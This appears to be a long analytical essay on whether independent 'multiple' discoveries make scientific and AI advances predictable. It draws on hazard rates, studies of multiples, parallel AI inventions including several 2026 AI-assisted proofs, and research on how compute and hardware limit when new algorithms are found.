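Independent discoveries of the same thing were often many years apart. In one study that Simonton cites, a fifth of multiples occurred within a single year, but more than a third were spread over a decade or longer. Mathematicians have been especially slow to notice earlier work. One example is the branching process, a model of how a population grows or dies out when each member has a random number of offspring. *Re-inventing Willis* traces it from Bienaymé and Cournot in the 1840s, through Galton and Watson in the 1870s, to Fisher in 1922 and several others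 by the 1940s.

Simonton takes such gaps as proof that no discovery becomes inevitable at a particular moment. His example is Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity went unnoticed for 35 years until three botanists reported them again in 1900. He asks how Mendel could have found the laws in the 1860s if the time was not right until 1900.

A hazard rate that changes over time is consistent with discovery in both the 1860s and 1900. The yearly chance of finding the laws may have been low in the 1860s, when Mendel was lucky or unusually able, and much higher by 1900. Shared conditions would then set the yearly chance, and luck would determine the year of discovery. Simonton's 2004 book takes a similar position, that chance is the main cause of discovery and the spirit of the times raises or limits the odds. Merton and Simonton then differ mainly over how high the hazard rate gets.

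Newer data suggest that how often a discovery is made independently varies greatly from one discovery to another. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiples, which are discoveries made independently more than once. They used Merton's 264 multiples, 1,434 that Simonton had gathered, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 that they identified from citation records. All four collections had more multiples with many independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

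We would expect a long tail if scientists look much harder for some discoveries than for others. Suppose nine-tenths of possible discoveries average 0.1 successes each and the remaining tenth average 3. About 8% of all possible discoveries would become multiples, and 95% of those would come from the popular tenth. About one multiple in ten would have six or more discoverers. If the same successes were spread evenly across all possible discoveries, fewer than one multiple in 10,000 would have that many.

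Li and colleagues side with Merton and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their citation data only weakly support so broad a claim. They count papers as multiples if each became widely cited in place of the same earlier work. This method correctly pairs Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both recast Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof in the 1930s, but two papers can also replace the same source while solving different problems. Li and colleagues add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration still affect when breakthroughs happen, so it may be impossible to predict when even an inevitable discovery will arrive.

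### Attempts to count

A list of discoveries that several people made independently shows that this happens but not how often, because nobody has made an equally thorough list of discoveries made only once. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several studies that tried to find the rate.

The oldest study is a survey by Warren Hagstrom, who questioned 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. Those figures cover many projects per person, so Clancy instead uses the 1.2% who said that a rival had already beaten them on their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, rivals would beat them on about 2.5% of projects before they finished.

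Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records, from the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, normally deposit each finished structure there before publication, and it usually stays confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had completed closely related work without knowing of each other's results. For 1999 to 2017, they found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

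Deryc Painter and colleagues compiled the technical terms in evolutionary medicine papers from 1991 to 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for new terms that also appeared in a later year. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through two or more papers in the same year. Some of those papers had the same authors, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is a plausible figure for independent cases.

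Michaël Bikard searched for independent discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same brackets, as scientists tend to do when two teams deserve credit for one finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. But his method could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers met both conditions, so the pairs are good examples of multiples but do not give a rate.

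Patents give the lowest estimate of how often discoveries are made independently. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide between them. Ina Ganguli and colleagues collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compared these with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and got a rate of about 0.02%.

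The patent figure probably misses many independent inventions. An inventor who hears that a rival has filed may drop the project, and the data include only interferences that reached a decision. Clancy also counted patents that examiners later cited when rejecting an application as not new. He estimated that at most 8% of patents see such a reinvention within ten years, or about 0.8% a year. This estimate is also uncertain, because some of the later applicants may have copied the patent, while other potential inventors searched the records and gave up.

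Counts of papers have a similar problem. When a team learns early of a rival's success and abandons its own work, that work doesn't appear in the Protein Data Bank or PubMed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

### From the rate of multiples to the length of the wait

A forecaster wants to know how long a discovery would have taken if its discoverer had not made it. Clancy offers a rough calculation. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2 to 3% chance of losing to a rival in that time. If the researcher gives up and the yearly chance stays the same, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the project takes two years, the same 2 to 3% is spread over both, so the yearly chance is about half as large and the probability rises to 74 to 82%.

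The next table extends the calculation to higher yearly chances. The mean wait is 1 divided by the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Mean wait | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Years until 95% are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 90% | 67% | 149 |
| 3% | 33 years | 86% | 54% | 99 |
| 10% | 10 years | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 50% | 2 years | 3% | about 1 in a million | 5 |

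If a discovery has a 2 or 3% chance of being made each year, a forecast of its date is almost worthless, because it could plausibly come next year or next century. If the chance is 50% a year, a forecaster can be confident that it will come within five years. Famous cases of people making the same discovery independently are compatible with either rate.

Clancy's calculation assumes that the yearly chance of discovery is constant over time and the same for every idea, though he questions both assumptions. The chance may rise as researchers learn more about subjects related to a missed idea, or fall as they move on to other subjects. The waits in Potter's survey suggest that it falls. There is also good evidence that the chance differs between ideas.

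### Important ideas attract more rivals

Hill and Stein estimated the importance of each protein structure with a statistical model that predicted a paper's citations from facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. In their main data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

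This result matters more for forecasting than most evidence about independent discoveries, because the model used only information from before the work began. The model measures how attractive a problem looked at the time, while a list of famous discoveries includes only those whose importance is obvious now.

Later citations support the same conclusion. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. In Hagstrom's survey, frequently cited scientists were more likely to say that a rival had beaten them to a result, even after he allowed for the number of papers they had written. Patent examiners who reject later applications as not new also cite valuable patents more often than other patents, according to a study by Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz that Clancy describes.

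On November 11, 1974, separate physics teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting both announced a new particle, the J/ψ meson, whose discovery overturned the theory that matter contains only three kinds of quark. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout explained how particles can have mass, and Peter Higgs reached the same idea independently.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, developed a way to find more such cases. They trained a model on the citations between physics papers to give each paper a position based on the later work that built on it. Two papers that report the same discovery should be very close together, because later researchers use them in the same way. Among papers from the same year, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 closest pairs. They checked the 80 papers in these pairs with more than 300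 citations each. Of these, 34 acknowledged an independent discovery by someone else, and in another 30 the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers.

The method had already selected papers that resembled each other, so the 34 out of 80 does not estimate how often important discoveries are made independently more than once. A proper estimate would start with a random sample of important papers, including those with no close match.

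Clancy assumes that an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. He did not measure that rate, but if it is right, only 12% of such ideas would remain unfound after 20 years. Both sides of the old argument could then be partly right, because most papers may be hard to replace even though most important discoveries would have been made anyway.

The exception is an idea whose importance becomes clear only after its discovery. Few people look for such an idea, so if the person working on it gives up, decades may pass before anyone tries again. It can still change a field, but a forecaster who relies on cases of independent discovery will tend to miss it.

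### When scientists cannot communicate

Communication stops researchers from repeating known discoveries, but it also makes independent discoveries of the same thing more likely by giving distant researchers the same knowledge and problems. If discoveries depend on these shared conditions, scientists who lose contact should gradually stop finding the same things.

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger used the First World War to study this. After 1914, journals from enemy countries took more than a year to arrive, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The researchers translated paper titles into English and used software to measure how similar the papers' subjects were. For each paper, they compared the five closest titles from its own side with the five closest from the enemy's.

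Before the war, American papers were about as similar to those of the Central Powers as to other American papers. During the war, the two sides' papers grew less similar every year. They stopped diverging once journals began to circulate again, but did not become as similar as they had been. Some of the difference could have arisen because the war gave each side different practical problems, rather than from the lack of communication.

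The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow from the 1930s, and how his student Vladimir Arnold opened a new field of geometry. American mathematicians did much less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. After the Iron Curtain fell, they cited Soviet papers far more often. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet colleague was able to help.

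So ideas can remain undiscovered for decades in a large and able community. But Borjas and Doran also found that the number of American mathematics papers and the citations to them hardly changed after the Soviet work arrived. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet results may have reached the West earlier, or that Americans may have already found them independently. He proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not left the Soviet Union and checking how many had an American counterpart. This would be one of the best available tests of whether important discoveries depend on the particular people who make them.

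### How narrowly multiples fix a date

Cases where several teams independently made the same discovery support forecasting a discovery when many people can see its value, many capable teams are trying to make it, and its prerequisites exist. One example is a form of attention for language models that needs less compute. The forecast should specify what the discovery will do, but not how it will work, because even when teams do make the same discovery independently, their versions often differ in detail.

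Forecasters can start estimating the hazard rate from the number of teams working on a problem. If five teams work independently and each has a 13% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁵, or 50%. The mean wait for the first success would then be two years, compared with almost eight for one team alone.

The 13% is hard to estimate because records of multiples include the successful teams but leave out most of the failures. Merton's complaint that nobody knows how many scientists a problem requires therefore still applies. The teams are also less independent than the formula assumes. If all five share a mistaken belief or lack the same tool, adding a sixth will hardly help, and the true chance that any of them succeeds may be far below 50%.

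Even a correct hazard rate gives a range of years. At 50% a year, the discovery has an even chance of coming in the first year and a 3% chance of taking more than five. At 10% a year, the range has to extend to 29 years to cover 95% of cases.

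## Parallel discoveries in AI

Several well-known AI methods came from two or more teams within weeks of each other. AI researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so most of the recent cases can be dated to the day. The cases differ mainly in how much one team could have learned from another.

### Five methods

Backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, works backwards from the error in a network's output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to that error. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in a master's thesis in Helsinki in 1970, as a way to study rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. In 1985 Yann LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States each published a closely related procedure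 for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a paper in *Nature* in October 1986.

The gap is 16 years if the general calculation counts as the discovery, but the 1985 and 1986 publications are only about a year apart. Every version uses the chain rule from 17th-century calculus, so a forecaster could not have predicted the 1980s date from a list of mathematical prerequisites. Cheaper computers and renewed interest in networks with several layers are more likely reasons the publications clustered then.

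A variational autoencoder learns to compress data, such as images, into a few random numbers and to generate new examples from them. Random steps normally block backpropagation, but the method avoids this by writing each random number as μ + σε, where the network outputs μ and σ, and ε is noise drawn from a fixed distribution. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted the idea on December 20, 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted the same trick 27 days later. Kingma and Welling then added a note to their paper saying that the DeepMind work was independent. The timing supports this, since four weeks is very little time to devise, test and write up such a method.

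Speculative decoding, like multi-query attention, speeds up text generation by cutting the time a large model spends waiting for data from memory. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small one gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). This rule and a second one for replacing rejected tokens ensure that the output has the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

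Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google posted a paper on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them, on November 30, 2022. They reported that it made a large model two to three times as fast. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted their version 64 days later and reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion parameters. Chen's team described the two projects as concurrent and independent, with the same core idea. But both teams worked for companies owned by Alphabet, and both could build on a simpler method of drafting and checking tokens that Google researchers had published in 2018. The coincidence would be stronger evidence that the method was likely to be discovered around then if the teams had worked for rival companies.

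Position interpolation lets a language model read longer texts than it was trained on. A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens does badly with a token at position 8,000, because its training included no positions that high. The method divides every position by a constant, here four, so that token 8,000 gets position 2,000. A short period of further training then adapts the model to the closer spacing. A hobbyist writing as kaiokendev described this method in a blog post in June 2023. About a week later, on June 27, a team at Meta posted a paper with the same method. The team wrote in the paper that they had heard of the blog post just before release.

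This case fits the method of waiting for the last prerequisite better than the other cases do. The trick required a position encoding published in 2021 and a good model that outsiders could modify. Meta's LLaMA, which used that encoding, came out in February 2023, and both discoveries followed within about four months.

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released reports on their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day, January 20, 2025. Each company had its model write long solutions to problems with checkable answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Both left out two more complicated techniques that many outsiders had expected to be necessary: searching through a tree of possible solutions, and training a separate model to score each step.

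### Independent discovery and fast copying

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have worked independently of each other, but both could already tell from OpenAI's o1 that the approach worked. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model of this kind, on September 12, 2024, 130 days before their reports. OpenAI did not publish the training procedure, but it announced that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering.

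Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can make it too and put effort into it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information. Copies can also take less compute to train than originals. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

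Even a company that knows exactly how to copy a discovery has to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Most companies also need time to find out what works. Going by these two cases, a forecaster who sees a convincing demonstration can expect the first good copies roughly four to seven months later. That range is far narrower than any forecast of the original discovery could be. The estimate is probably too optimistic, though, because both cases are successful copies, and a laboratory that tries for two years and fails attracts little attention.

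To judge whether two teams made a discovery independently, it is better to check when the later team started and what it knew by then, because publication dates alone can't show whether it copied. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The night before, KSL reports, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released a statement about his work on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two had begun the previous year and had been preparing to publish their results.

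The announcements came a day apart, but OpenAI had started only on September 1, after hearing a rumour that a Millennium Prize problem had been solved. (The seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier-Stokes, each carry a $1 million prize.) Its model then took 88 hours, using up to 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI said it saw none of the pair's work before they released it, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if no data leaked, the rumour may have led OpenAI to think the time was right to try.

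In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer recalls that everyone agreed Navier-Stokes would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. This forecast was correct about the order of discoveries but did not include a date.

### Two proofs in one day

In July 2026 two teams solved the same problem within hours of each other, with help from the same AI model. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message so that two separated people can both read it once they learn the key. If the message is a single bit, the two people can agree on a guess and both be right half the time, so a good scheme must keep their chance of success very close to 50%. Earlier in 2026 other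 researchers had proved that such a scheme exists, but theirs took far too long to run.

The new proofs showed that a fast scheme works too. With n quantum bits, the chance that both people recover the message is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2^n ÷ (4^n − 1))

which is about 50.05% for n = 20.

Two papers submitted on July 23 solved the same open problem in quantum encryption, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his paper 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew of the other. They learned of the overlap because Ragavan had sent a draft to one of Ananth's students, who heard about the other proof in a meeting the same day.

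Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's model that runs several AI agents in parallel. Ananth and Sahai used it in a system built at UCLA that makes models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan let the agents work for two hours at a time and redirected them in between. As he explains in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026), the agents' early proofs left the eavesdropper with a fixed advantage over guessing. He pushed them towards simpler techniques, and they found the complete proof in the sixth round. He calls the two teams' constructions and proofs "essentially identical", apart from different arguments for one step. The teams later merged their work into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), with the main proofs checked by computer.

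The teams had a great deal in common. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month. GPT-5.6 had become generally available on July 9, two weeks before the proofs, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Anne Broadbent, who helped found the modern field, had also published a very similar scheme with several colleagues that year, without fully proving its security. Ananth realised just before posting that he had seen the scheme somewhere.

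It is unclear how much of the coincidence the model explains. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, but both the model and several of the key papers were new in 2026, so either or both could have made the difference. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, argues in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026) that two results obtained with the same model may not be independent, even if the researchers worked with it in different ways. He concedes that the problem may have had one natural solution, which would have led different models to the same proof.

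Another pair of proofs, from August 2026, suggests that the problem itself played a large part. Both concern two separated people who each try to guess the same randomly chosen yes-or-no fact about a hidden message. Several earlier papers had left open whether two people who can both do this better than chance can also both recover the whole message. For *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states* (2026), Coladangelo, Liu and Xie gave GPT-5.6 Ultra the two July papers and had a proof after a few exchanges. A day after they posted it, Ananth posted his own answer, *Non-Local Search-to-Decision over F2, and More* (2026), written using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

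This time, closely related models answered the same question in the same week with quite different proofs. Coladangelo and colleagues show that if the two people both guess correctly 55% of the time, they can both recover the message with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Ananth's method guarantees a probability of only 1 in 10^44.

Specialists do not always agree on which papers in this burst were independent. Ananth and colleagues describe another July paper, by Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, as concurrent and independent, but *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) describes the same paper as a generalisation of Ananth and Sahai's result.

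### Model releases as a predictor

Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. If that habit spreads, the date of a solution will depend less on when somebody thinks of trying and more on when a model becomes good enough. The hazard rate would then jump after each major model release and fall again as people solved the problems the new model could handle. A problem still unsolved after three months of serious attempts would probably stay unsolved until the next model or a new idea from elsewhere arrived.

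When teams share a model, parallel discoveries can also become more common even if no team's chance of success improves. Suppose a new model can solve 10% of the open problems in a field, and any competent team that uses it on one of those succeeds. Two teams that choose the same problem will then both succeed 10% of the time, compared with 1% if their chances were 10% each but independent.

Extra teams add less to the chance of a discovery when they all rely on the same model. If five teams each have an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. If all five depend on one model that either can or cannot solve the problem, the chance stays at 13%. A forecaster should therefore count the different models and approaches in use as well as the teams.

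The July and August proofs are weak evidence for a forecasting rule because they are known successes and don't show how many problems GPT-5.6 failed to solve. A fair test would list open problems before a release and compare how many are solved in the two months before it and the two months after. The rule may also work less well for AI algorithms than for proofs, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks of expensive experiments.

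### What a list of examples cannot show

The table gives the dates and gaps for all the pairs except Navier-Stokes, with the two cases of copying at the end.

| Advance | Earlier team | Later team | Gap | What the later team shared or knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, October 1986 | 16 years | Old mathematics; different fields |
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, December 20, 2013 | Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, January 16, 2014 | 27 days | The same research literature |
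| Speculative decoding | Google, November 30, 2022 | DeepMind, February 2, 2023 | 64 days | Parent company and a 2018 method |
| Position interpolation | kaiokendev, June 2023 | Meta, June 27, 2023 | About a week | LLaMA and its position encoding |
| Simple training for reasoning | DeepSeek, January 20, 2025 | Moonshot AI, January 20, 2025 | Same day | The example of o1 |
| Fast unclonable encryption | Ananth and Sahai, July 23, 2026 | Ragavan, July 23, 2026 | 3 hours 18 minutes | The same talk, model and recent papers |
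| Recovering a message from shared guesses | Coladangelo, Liu and Xie, August 2026 | Ananth, August 2026 | 1 day | Closely related models and the July papers |
| Copy of o1 | OpenAI, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek, January 20, 2025 | 130 days | That the approach worked |
| Near-copy of AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, 2020 | An academic team, 2021 | Within 7 months | That the approach worked, and a few details |

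The gaps in the table would be short whether or not AI advances arrive almost on schedule. Papers now spread within days, so a later team can usually count as independent only if it had nearly finished when the earlier one published. Suppose the later team must finish within four months. If another team has a 50% chance per year of making a given discovery, 21% of discoveries will be made independently by a second team in that time, because 1 − 0.5^(1/3) is 0.21. If the chance is only 5% per year, about 2% will. The pairs in the table would look the same in both cases, with gaps of at most four months, but without the first team, the world would have waited about two years for the discovery in the first case and about twenty in the second.

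The two cases differ in the share of advances that were discovered independently more than once, and a list of such advances is not enough to calculate that share. The rates counted in other fields, mostly around 2 to 3%, may not apply to machine learning, where more people work on the same few problems and experiments are quicker. To measure the share properly, researchers would need to choose advances without regard to whether they were discovered more than once, such as every method in a leading model whose design is public. They would then look for independent versions of each one and record when they found none. They would still miss discoveries that companies kept secret and projects that teams dropped on seeing a rival's paper, so the result would be a minimum.

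The Transformer would be a hard case for such a census. There is no well-known example of another team independently building a translation system from attention alone. But on May 8, 2017, five weeks before the Transformer paper, researchers at Facebook posted a translation system called ConvS2S that also avoided processing text one token at a time. It used attention alongside convolutions, which combine each token with its neighbours. The Transformer matched or beat ConvS2S with less than a twentieth of the training compute.

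Two teams built good translation systems that spring that processed all the tokens of a sentence at once during training. Both were trying to make better use of graphics chips, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at the same time. A forecast that somebody would soon build such a system would have come true with either team's work. A forecast of an architecture made only of attention would have depended on the Google team, and nobody can tell from the record how long that architecture would have taken without them.

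## Compute as a condition for finding and using an algorithm

Google and Facebook both designed their translation systems of spring 2017 for graphics chips. Neither design would have had the same advantage on the processors that most AI researchers had used ten years earlier. Some researchers think that new methods usually arrive only once suitable hardware exists, and that anyone who can forecast computing power can therefore forecast algorithms too.

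### Waiting for hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early advocate of this view. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the same pace that researchers get faster computers. One of his examples was software that reads printed text. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers ran at about 10 million instructions per second (MIPS), programmers hand-coded detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

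Moravec's best evidence was a long pause in the growth of computing power available to AI programs. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets had shrunk and research groups used progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for recognising speech and driving cars began to work.

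The pause is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cuts that kept computers slow also limited how many people could do the research. Researchers still found methods during the pause, which spans both Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Large networks trained with backpropagation weren't practical until much later.

To forecast when humanlike machines would arrive, Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job and estimated its power at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated its power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his forecasts had changed.

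| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations per second needed | When they would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | About 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

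The early forecasts depended on huge projects that nobody funded. The later forecasts, which depended only on computing getting cheaper, have held up much better. In 2017, Google's team trained the Transformer on a single machine that could do about 85 trillion FLOP per second. That is close to Moravec's figure for the brain, although the machine cost far more than $1,000 and FLOP are not quite the same as instructions.

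But predicting when hardware will arrive doesn't tell us which algorithm will run on it. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. The Transformer suggests that Moravec and McCarthy were both partly right, since it needed modern chips but also had to be invented.

The kind of computing power matters as well as the amount. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need, because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel to memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and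 animation, turned out to do these multiplications well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

Software can hold back an idea in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

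Hooker argues that chips are slow to develop. A new one takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and it is worth making only if its use will last more than three years. Forecasters can therefore infer that a method is unlikely to spread within about three years if it runs badly on both current chips and those already in development. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that AI companies use.

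Hooker admits that nobody can easily show what would have happened with different hardware. Capsule networks may have been a good idea that didn't suit the available chips, or just worse than the alternatives.

### The compute it takes to find a method

Researchers need compute to find a method and show that it works, which limits how early it can be proposed. Some methods beat older ones only in large training runs, so the compute available to users limits how early those methods can be adopted. The amounts needed for research and for use can differ by a factor of thousands.

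Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the research compute behind 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each method, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, and noted the total speed of the chips.

The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Barnett uses for comparison, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip could repeat all the experiments in 28 hours. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used the most compute of any method on the list. It took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as the Transformer experiments.

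Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP. Most of these spread a calculation over many chips without changing its result, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. The inventors still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, divides the data that training keeps in memory among many chips. Its team used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, about 600 times that of the Transformer team's machine.

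Barnett then asked which methods researchers could have found under strict limits on compute or hardware. About half of the methods needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result for hardware is less certain than the one for total compute, because Barnett could find no hardware speed for 13 of the 36 methods, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP.

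Research has also become more expensive. Excluding methods that needed almost no FLOP, the compute behind a new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware researchers used grew 2.14-fold a year, while computing per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so they were spending more money. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 1,600 times as much as the Transformer.

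Barnett calculates that if these trends continue to 2028, the median new method that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. This is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

The extrapolation assumes that researchers use more compute because they need it, but they may use more because they have more. With less, they could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The compute used to find a method also grew more slowly than the compute used to train notable AI models, which increased about 4.1-fold a year by one 2024 estimate. At those rates, the compute used for a typical discovery falls by more than a third each year as a share of a notable model's training compute.

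Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments. Suppose a team tries 20 ideas, uses 10^20 FLOP on each and publishes the one that works. Its paper reports 10^20 FLOP, but the team used 2 × 10^21 in total. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the ratio of total to reported compute, and Barnett suggests asking researchers about it. The teams used at least as much compute as his figures show, but a more careful team might have needed less.

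The figures also omit later tests at larger scale, earlier work that each method built on, and anything companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. These gaps matter most to forecasters estimating how many teams could make a particular discovery. Thousands of teams could make a discovery that takes one chip for a few days, but perhaps only a few dozen could make one that takes 1,000 chips. In the one-chip case, the hazard rate depends mostly on how many of the teams try.

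### The compute at which a method pays

The most detailed evidence on when methods help comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They measured how much more compute it took to train a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters when they replaced one part at a time with an older version.

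Every gain was below 2. Applying normalization before each step of the network instead of after it gave 1.87, and AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67. Rotary position encoding, a way of marking the order of tokens, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function called SwiGLU gave 1.17. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference.

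Four changes made after 2017 also produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains would suggest. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, but a Transformer with all four changes was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none, based on curves fitted to many runs, or 2.7 times based on a comparison of individual runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts developed together suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a new design than it did in the old one. A forecaster who multiplies gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

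They then tested whether the gains change with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the older type that the Transformer replaced, with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each type they fitted a scaling law with constants A and α:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is loss, C is compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The fitted value of α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

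The gain from switching follows from setting the two losses equal. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) = C^0.28

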